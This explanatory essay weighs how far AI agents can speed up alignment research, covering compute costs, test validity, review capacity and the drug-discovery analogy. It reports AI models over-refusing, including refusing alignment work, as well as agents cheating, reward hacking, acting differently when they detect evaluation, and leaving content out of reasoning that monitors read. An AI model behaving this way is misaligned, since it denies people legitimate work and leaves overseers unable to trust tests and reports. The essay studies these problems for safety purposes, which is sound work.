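AI agents doing research need chips to think as well as to run experiments. In the ten-failures study, a small experiment, five agents' thinking cost $960 over 48 hours, about four times the roughly $240 that their 80 or so chip-hours of training would have cost.

With larger models, the balance reverses and chip time costs more than thinking. In the same study's week-long runs, assuming again that each agent cost $4 an hour, the thinking came to about $8,000 per model and the 16,000 chip-hours came to $48,000. For a frontier model, thinking would probably be a tiny part of the total cost.

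Each agent in the ten-failures study tried 30 to 44 methods in up to 48 hours. In 48 hours, one chip could have trained 96 methods at half an hour each, so keeping 1,000 chips busy would take 2,000 to 3,000 agents. Inference for the agents would cost $400,000 to $600,000 over that time, and the chips would cost about $144,000. A lab that wants to make full use of cheap experiments would therefore need to budget mainly for the agents.

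Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. Real agents may write much less. A similar number of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and together they averaged about 35 billion tokens a day, although some may have joined late. Lermen's estimate also assumes that the agents have enough compute for their experiments. If they don't, they will spend more time waiting, or write a great deal about experiments that nobody has run.

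### Are institutions the real barrier?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that this whole discussion focuses on the wrong constraint. It holds that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research. On this version, AI capability limits how productive alignment research is, so the research will speed up as more capable models bring greater risks, and developers could leave most of the work to a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

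Cycle times alone give some reason to doubt the forecast. The table shows how many experiments fit into the critical period if they run one after another, with no time between them for thinking or review.

| Length of one experiment | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 8,760 | 17,520 |
| One week | 26 | 52 |
| 33 days (the reinforcement learning example) | 5 | 10 |
| Three months | 2 | 4 |

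Researchers who can learn from half-hour runs could make enormous progress in that time, while researchers who need three-month runs could correct their mistakes only once or twice. More intelligence would help only by making each run more informative or unnecessary.

It is harder to say whether institutions matter more than intelligence. Somebody has to reserve chips for safety, give researchers access to unreleased models, and have the authority to delay a release because of a bad result. A more intelligent model cannot make those decisions for a company, at least while people remain in charge. These arrangements also take time to set up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests, for example, that companies could use each new model for a month of safety research before using it to improve capabilities. A company would need to agree to that rule before the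 AI race was at its fastest.

But some institutional obstacles look easy to remove. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on agents lacking context and tools, and concludes that the company could still make easy gains by providing them. AI can do much of that work. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude refused alignment work too often, which a developer can presumably fix with training.

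Africa thinks the main bottleneck is instead turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as good at this over the 18 months from March 2026, and did not expect a larger jump. If he is right, alignment research is short of a kind of thinking, and the position paper contrasts intelligence and institutions too sharply. Institutions would still decide whether people with good judgement had the time and chips to use it.

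The share of compute a company gives to capabilities research also affects how much calendar time there is for alignment experiments. In Gan's model, a period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months if capabilities research gets half of the company's compute. Cutting that share to a quarter extends the period by 4.1 months, enough time for one more three-month experiment.

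## Do tests on today's models predict how stronger models will behave?

Another experiment helps only if its result still holds for the models that people later build and use. Alignment benchmarks, automated audits and experiments on small models are cheap substitutes for observing how those later models behave, much as screening a drug against an isolated protein is a substitute for a trial in patients. Their value depends on their predictive validity, or how closely their results track that behavior.

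Scannell and Bosley distinguish predictive validity from reliability. A test is reliable if it gives the same result each time. A larger sample can make a test more reliable, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A lab that runs each audit 1,000 times instead of 100 will know the audit score more precisely but may learn nothing new about how the model treats its users.

A fix that does well on a benchmark still has to work in everyday use, on more capable models, and when nobody is testing the model. Each of these changes in conditions lowers the correlation between the benchmark score and how well the fix works in the end. If the errors introduced by each change are unrelated, the correlations multiply. Three changes with a hypothetical correlation of 0.7 each would leave an overall correlation of about 0.34.

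But the tests' errors may well be related, and then agreement between two tests is very weak evidence that either is accurate. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with an audit, and the audit has a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour in use, the benchmark's correlation with behaviour in use could be anything from −0.27 to 0.97. Scannell and Bosley warn that early decisions in drug research can look successful because the next test agrees with them, even when they don't improve the odds of approval. The Petri audits that supported the agents' repairs in Anthropic's ten-failures study are also only a next test, not a measure of behaviour in use.

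### What a weak test does to a large search

A typical run in that study tried about 150 methods. Under the drug-discovery model, which assumes normal distributions, the highest of 150 scores averages about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the benchmark's correlation with the real outcome is 0.3, the top-scoring method's expected real outcome is 0.3 × 2.65, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A method that good would rank about 32nd of the 150 on the real outcome. In about one search in five, the top-scoring method would be worse than the average method.

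Trying ten times as many methods raises the expected gain to about 1.0. Improving the correlation to 0.4 raises it to about 1.06 with the original 150 methods. With the weaker test, the agents would need to try about 2,800 methods to match that gain, and about 110,000 to match the gain from a correlation of 0.5. Trying 2,800 is affordable on small models, where 150 methods cost roughly $1,200 in agents and chips, but trying 110,000 would cost nearly $900,000 for each failure.

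Nobody knows the real correlations, and 0.3 is only an illustration. They may also be lower among the best methods than across all methods, which matters because the choice is between the best ones. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches in which agents could train a method only if another model judged it surprising. For power seeking, the winning surprising method scored about the same on the benchmarks as the winner of the ordinary search but was far safer in the Petri audit. For sycophancy, the winning surprising method did better than the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model.

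The normal model may even be too optimistic, because it leaves out methods that score very high for irrelevant reasons. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%.

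### From benchmark scores to everyday use

Few researchers have compared alignment scores with what happens after release. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) introduces a benchmark covering 37 kinds of behaviour but leaves checking the scores against incident reports and user complaints to future work. Companies collect a lot of data on their products, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that these data show whether a system meets the company's goals and do not validate the claims people make from benchmarks.

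OpenAI has tried to measure directly how well a test predicts a model's behaviour in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers then compared the results with the same checks on the newer model's real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates of misbehaviour.

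Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is the wrong measure for choosing between models, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the forecasts did.

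The simulation is better judged by whether it predicts which way a rate will move. It got the direction right for 84% of the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared it with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%, barely better than chance.

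These percentages can be turned into rough correlations. In the normal model, if rises and falls are equally likely,

chance of predicting the direction correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

By this formula, 54% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, and 92% to about 0.97. Both correlations are probably too high, because the comparison left out small changes, which are harder to predict. They are also very uncertain. The standard test covers nine kinds of misbehaviour, so three releases allow at most 27 comparisons. A correlation of 0.3 would give 60%, and 27 comparisons are too few to distinguish 60% from 54%.

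The simulation's worst error on GPT-5.4 was for a kind of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

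Accurate simulation is hardest when a model uses tools whose results depend on the outside world, as agents constantly do. OpenAI's researchers also tried using public conversations instead of private ones, so that outsiders could run the same kind of test. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that public conversations still helped to predict failures in use, but worked worst for technical and agentic misalignment. The method is therefore weakest for automated alignment researchers, which are agents doing technical work and which developers plan to rely on.

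### When a model recognises the test

A test can misrepresent real use even if the model believes the situation is real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of testing a model on designing a company's security from scratch when its actual job will be something else. A separate problem arises if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result.

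Signs that models recognize they are being tested have become much more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Signs of awareness appeared in 1–2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 20.6% with later experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), says that in one test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The tests differ, so these figures do not form a trend line, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still behave as it otherwise would.

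Apollo's experiments suggest that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they induced it. On this evidence, tests make models look safer than they are.

OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue past a warning it would otherwise have respected.

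Hsu and Arnesen then checked whether the guess itself mattered. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them substantially. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the model thinks the test is about, so a developer can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

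If evaluation awareness shifted every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and the test would predict just as well. In an automated search, however, awareness may affect some candidates more than others. A repair could raise a model's score by making it more honest or by making it better at spotting tests of honesty. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness in their experiments on larger models.

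That check is reliable only if awareness is measured accurately. The easiest way to measure it is to look for places where the model writes that it may be in a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also examined models' internal activity, because a model can adjust its behaviour without writing anything about a test. It found almost no written awareness in most of the open models it surveyed. It also concluded that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is, so adding convincing detail to an odd request may do little to reduce awareness.

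Building tests from real use partly avoids this problem. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real conversations, and much less often than in traditional tests. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the dangerous situations that artificial tests are designed to create, so developers still need both.

### Tests that read a model's reasoning

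Many safety checks rely on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The monitor in the ten-failures study, for example, read the agents' reasoning to check whether they had cheated. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, described this readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety that might be fragile.

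The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since been tracking it in tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that support monitorability (the extent to which monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable) are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes.

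AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

Suppose agents cheat in 10% of runs, and a monitor that reads their reasoning catches 90% of the cheating and never raises a false alarm. It flags 9% of runs, and about 1% of the runs it passes involve cheating. Now suppose a new model cheats just as often but writes down less of its reasoning, so the monitor catches only half of the cheating. It flags 5% of runs, and about 5% of the runs it passes involve cheating. The number of flags has fallen by almost half, and a developer could easily mistake the drop for progress.

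The same problem affects any comparison between generations of models. The ten-failures study found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. If a future study found a lower rate, its researchers would have to show that the monitor had not become less sensitive. They could have a model cheat on purpose in some runs and count how many of those the monitor catches, although deliberate cheating may not look like the spontaneous kind.

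AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to continue. It found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that reading chains of thought "has no good substitute now".

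### From today's models to stronger ones

The evidence on whether repairs carry over to larger models is mixed. The agents' repairs in the ten-failures study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 achieved almost nothing. Neither result gives the correlation between how well repairs work on small models and how well they work on large ones. To estimate it, researchers would have to apply many repairs, including mediocre ones, to both a small model and a large one and compare the rankings, but developers normally try only the best ones on the large model.

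Forecasts of what stronger models can do have recently been poor in at least one relevant area. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict models' time horizon on tasks done without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when the same group tested GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, it probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, though it solved too many of the tasks for them to give a precise figure.

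In March 2026, OpenAI published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The title was reassuring and accurately described the models of the time, but by December AISI was reporting that newer models had better control. A safety argument that relies on models being unable to do something may therefore no longer hold when the next model is released.

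The direction of change has been easier to predict than its size. The forecasters correctly expected unwritten reasoning to improve but badly underestimated how fast. OpenAI's simulated deployments usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more common, but many of the predicted rates were off by a factor of two or more. Knowing the direction is enough to decide which failures to work on, but deciding whether to release a model may depend on the size of the change.

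Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark that most models pass can no longer rank them, and Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model as tasks become easier. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* argues that no fixed benchmark will work for all future systems. One way to test for cheating is to plant a flaw in a task and see whether the model exploits it. Testing a system much more capable than people this way would require flaws too subtle for people to devise. The essay concludes that developers will need trustworthy AI systems to help build the tests for the next ones, so each set of tests would depend on the one before.

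### No equivalent of a clinical trial

A drug company eventually finds out whether its early tests were any good by seeing whether the drug helps patients. Scannell and Bosley call this final judgement, usually a regulator's approval, the gold standard. The company can stop a trial if volunteers come to harm, and researchers can check their laboratory tests against drugs with known results.

For a much more capable AI system, the equivalent trial would be to give it real power and see what it does. If the system were misaligned, the damage might be impossible to undo. A trial with limited power would be safer, but good behaviour there might not show how the system would act with more power. So for the systems that worry them most, alignment researchers lack a later, more definitive test against which to judge their benchmarks and audits.

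The best reply is that developers can predict one generation at a time, using each new generation of models to partly check the tests developed on the previous one. OpenAI already does this with its simulated deployments, forecasting a model's behavior before release and scoring the forecast afterward. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict which failures will appear in the next. A developer that recorded how well every test and repair held up in later generations would gradually learn which ones to trust.

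Comparing test results with how released models behave should work well for failures that are common and visible. OpenAI set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, or one case in 33,000. Rarer failures could escape notice, and so could any that look like good behaviour to the model doing the checking. Evidence also accumulates slowly, because telling a good test from a mediocre one can take hundreds of cases, as it does in drug research, and an AI company releases only a handful of major models a year. Each release allows many comparisons, but they are not independent, because one change in training can affect many kinds of behaviour.

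Tests on one generation of models also predict the next generation's behavior better when the two are more similar. A check on models that could manage six minutes of unwritten reasoning provided little evidence about a model that can manage 40 minutes. Smaller steps between releases would make each check more informative, but developers would have to be willing to take them and to wait for the results.

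Automated research could leave developers less time to observe each generation of models before the next arrives. If it cut the time between generations from six months to six weeks, developers would have more generations to learn from, but a failure that takes three months of use to show up would be discovered only after about two newer generations had arrived.

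## Can research be reviewed as fast as AI produces it?

A developer that automates alignment research will probably have more results than its staff can read carefully. Software companies already have this problem with code, and economists and computer scientists have begun to measure how these companies cope.

### More code, fewer comments

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

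Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

If careful human review had been a hard limit, the extra code should have piled up or caused more trouble later. AI-written changes did take about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. But developers merged nearly as large a share of their pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

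This is good evidence against a simple review bottleneck. He and his colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Their percentages imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of the work. That does little harm if much of the earlier review was unnecessary, but reversals reveal only the faults that people notice quickly.

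In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed code further, through to its release to users. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
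|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The two studies roughly agree about pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the gain disappeared between the pull request and the release. They attribute this to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and launching apps, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Under the formula that forecasters use for thinking and compute, with equal weights and this elasticity, unlimited AI output could raise a stage's output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

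Review may not be the main reason, though. A release can contain more changes than it used to, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had risen, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves.

Code for AI research is also getting less human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. By then, reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes with no sign of AI.

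### Scientists with longer queues

Scientists also report a backlog, but the delay often comes from experiments. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or collecting data.

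Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Just over half therefore keep at least three quarters of the time they save. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. Their quality matters because a backlog of poor hypotheses would be much less of a loss.

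Scientists seem to check AI output more often when it matters more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

The effort needed to check research depends heavily on the field. Software can verify a formal proof, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in living cells. But even mathematicians may fall behind. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing AI system, predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

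### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research lacks the checks that expose errors in some other fields. A bad code change often breaks something, and a false hypothesis in biology fails in the lab. The researchers assume, for the sake of argument, that the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

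In their argument, the purpose of the research is to give a developer the overall safety assessment it needs before deploying a new model. This assessment is an estimate of how likely the model is to be covertly pursuing its own goals, and it has to be based on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

Turning that evidence into an estimate is a fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear, checkable criterion of success. People find some fuzzy tasks easy, such as telling whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. They are much less reliable at judging how far an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model applies to a new frontier model. Routine work also involves such judgements. For example, an agent running an audit has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret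 a transcript.

If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the agents will learn to produce work that reviewers find convincing, and the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers would have more to read and less time for each paper, and later research might rest on arguments that people can't follow.

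Most sciences correct bad judgement through experiments. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after experiments and the theory of relativity contradicted it. In alignment, the experiment that exposes an error could be the release of a misaligned model that a large body of careful-looking research had wrongly found to be safe.

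Much of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues mostly cite errors in AI research that people caught, which can't show how many errors went unnoticed. Strange mistakes could even help mixed teams, because people and AI reviewers would overlook different things. Developers also get some feedback from each generation of models before they build the next. The argument about combining evidence is harder to answer, because it applies even if every study is sound.

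### Ten studies with one blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, which is odds of 0.25. Each study passes a safe model 90% of the time and a misaligned one 30% of the time, so a pass is three times as likely if the model is safe. Suppose also that there is a chance *q* that all the studies share a blind spot, in which case they pass a misaligned model just as often as a safe one. If the model passes *n* studies in a row,

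odds that it is misaligned = 0.25 × [q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ]

The table compares fully independent studies (q = 0) with studies that have a 10% chance of a shared blind spot. All the numbers are invented.

| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment, independent studies | Chance of misalignment, possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

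The blind spot hardly matters with one study, but with ten, a developer who wrongly treats them as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, because what remains comes from the possibility that the whole approach is flawed. One extra study that is equally accurate but cannot share the blind spot would reduce the risk from 2.4% to 0.8%.

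Human researchers also share assumptions, so *q* is not zero for them. Bowkis and colleagues expect *q* to be higher for agents that share the same parameters, training data and training methods. Agents would also produce many more studies, and ignoring the overlap does the most damage in large collections of studies.

### Judging the research or the researcher

Reviewers can also consider how a piece of research was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and distinguishes it from output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most people do some of both. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The manager's review is still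 good enough if there are independent reasons to trust the employee.

People can usually assume that human colleagues are trying to do good research, but they would have to gather evidence before trusting AI agents. They could train an agent on easy problems and test it on slightly harder ones that people can still check, to estimate how it would do on problems they can't check. They could also study its internal workings for signs of deception.

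Judging the process makes a large volume of papers easier to review, because a random sample may be enough. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen papers and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the papers contain a serious error they would have recognised. This holds whether the agents wrote ten thousand papers or a million. At four hours per paper, the sample would take one person 30 working weeks. But it wouldn't reveal errors that reviewers don't recognise, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

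Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of judging the output varies a great deal within alignment research, and compares it with other fields.

| How people judge the work | Where this is common | How well people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a number improved | Much of capabilities research, some alignment research | Very well |
| Compare it with experiments or check the mathematics | Physics, biology, experimental alignment research, some capabilities research | Fairly well |
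| Think and argue about it | Philosophy, predicting the distant future, theories of how AI could go wrong | Poorly, with lasting disagreement |

How people can test an idea matters more than how abstract it is. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could check. Experimental alignment research has some advantages over biology, since researchers can inspect and change every part of a model and repeat experiments quickly.

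Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields have evaluation problems too. A company that wants AI to invent drugs or plan its business also has to tell good work from work that only looks good, so it has a financial reason to find better methods. The methods might arrive too late for alignment, though, if companies automate AI research before other sciences.

He is hopeful mainly because he thinks the easier part of alignment research can help with the harder part. Developers could first automate experimental work, then use it to test evaluation methods. They could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. Or they could plant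 subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI to match the best human alignment researchers won't need major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about the experimental work, because they think it contains many small judgements that feed into the larger ones. Developers could test a method of evaluation on questions with known answers, and should stop trusting it if it fails. If it succeeds, they still have to decide whether it will work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

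### Making the work easier to check

One remedy is to split a fuzzy task into smaller parts. A person who can't judge a whole safety assessment may be able to judge whether a particular experiment is relevant to it. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but experts will still disagree about some of them. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody divided it into small questions and AI systems debated each one.

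Someone also has to combine the answers about each part into an overall answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods don't do this well when the answers are probabilities with correlated errors. In the example of the ten studies, a reviewer could judge every study correctly and still get the overall risk wrong by a factor of thousands.

Clearer write-ups could expose some of the overlap. In a LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter suggests flagging assumptions and datasets that several projects share, so that reviewers can discount evidence that isn't independent. However, agents can only flag the assumptions they recognise, and a blind spot they share is hard for them to see. The commenter also objects that this way of working has not yet proved good enough to replace the usual one.

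Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount people have to review instead. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it had learned. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would measure the quality of the summary. People could then read everything that mattered. But a summary that repeats the original papers' mistakes can still get a perfect score.

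The software company's solution was to have AI do the reviewing. AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, and a second agent could try to replicate a result or work solely on refuting it. So far, this seems to reduce people's workload less than one might expect. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed programmers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. But interviews suggested that people may turn to AI because they already have too much to review, so the survey can't rule out that the tools help.

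An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI whose work it reviews. Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap, but these models learn from much of the same text. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes a materials study in which agents from two model families did and checked much of the work. It warns that agreement between the two families does not guarantee correctness, and says that the human researchers did not check every AI output line by line.

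Developers could measure how well any of these remedies works before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The organisers would know how many errors were hidden, so they could calculate the share that each method of review caught. However, the exercise would test these methods only on errors that somebody had thought of.

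## How far does the experience of chemistry and drug discovery carry over?

Much of the case for expecting evaluation to limit alignment research comes from materials labs and drug companies, so it depends on an analogy. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using analogies. A predictive analogy infers that two things with some properties in common share another, as when Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that planets similar to Earth might also have life. A generative analogy only suggests a way of working. For example, in the 1950s the physicist George Gamow treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, which gave biologists something to try but not the answer.

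Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison between medicine and machine learning is useful for generating ideas. If the same is true of drug discovery and alignment, researchers can draw on the history of drug discovery for ideas about what to measure, such as how well a benchmark predicts later behaviour. They can't use that history to predict how fast alignment research will go.

### Feature by feature

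Published comparisons are mixed. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that automation has gone furthest in computational fields, where software can easily rerun and check experiments. Chemistry and medicine need physical tests, which take longer to give results. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* nevertheless argues that AI safety is harder to test than medicine or chemistry. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, finds that the two industries test their products similarly early on but very differently later.

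The factors in the first five rows of the table favour faster alignment research, and those in the last three make it harder. Rows marked "Inference" are based on the history of these fields rather than on a published comparison.

| Feature | Chemistry and drug discovery | Alignment research | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an experiment | Needs new material each time | Needs only the saved code and model | *AutoResearch AI* |
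| Cost of an experiment | Trials stay slow and expensive | Falls as algorithms improve | Forethought, for manufacturing and AI research |
| Breakdowns | Jams, spills, missing ingredients | Faults in chips and software | Inference |
| Looking inside | Often unclear how a drug works | Every number is readable, but few are understood | Ratti and Zuchowski, who stress the similarity |
| A rising bar | Strict regulators, cheap older drugs | No close equivalent | Inference |
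| Reaction to a test | None in a molecule | The model may behave differently | Cold Takes |
| Object of study | The human body stays the same | Each generation of models is different | Cold Takes |
| When errors show | Usually in a trial | Perhaps only after release | Bowkis and colleagues |

### What is easier with software

The chemists who disputed A-Lab's "novel" compounds had to reconstruct its measurements from published graphs. Critics of an alignment experiment can download the trained model, if the developer has released it, and run a different test on it the same day. Repeated training runs can differ, but researchers can record the random choices that cause the differences, whereas chemists can't record the position of every grain in a powder.

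The falling cost of experiments probably matters more. Better algorithms make alignment experiments cheaper, at least those that don't need frontier models, and drug trials have no equivalent. AI could help find suitable patients faster, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests, but it can't make a disease progress faster so that a trial ends sooner.

Avoiding jams and spills helps less than it seems, because few of A-Lab's operations failed and the furnace took most of the time anyway. Computers also fail in less obvious ways. Ratti and Zuchowski cite research on hardware that degrades silently, for example by continuing to work only partly. Unlike a jammed rack, such a fault can put a wrong number in the results without stopping the experiment.

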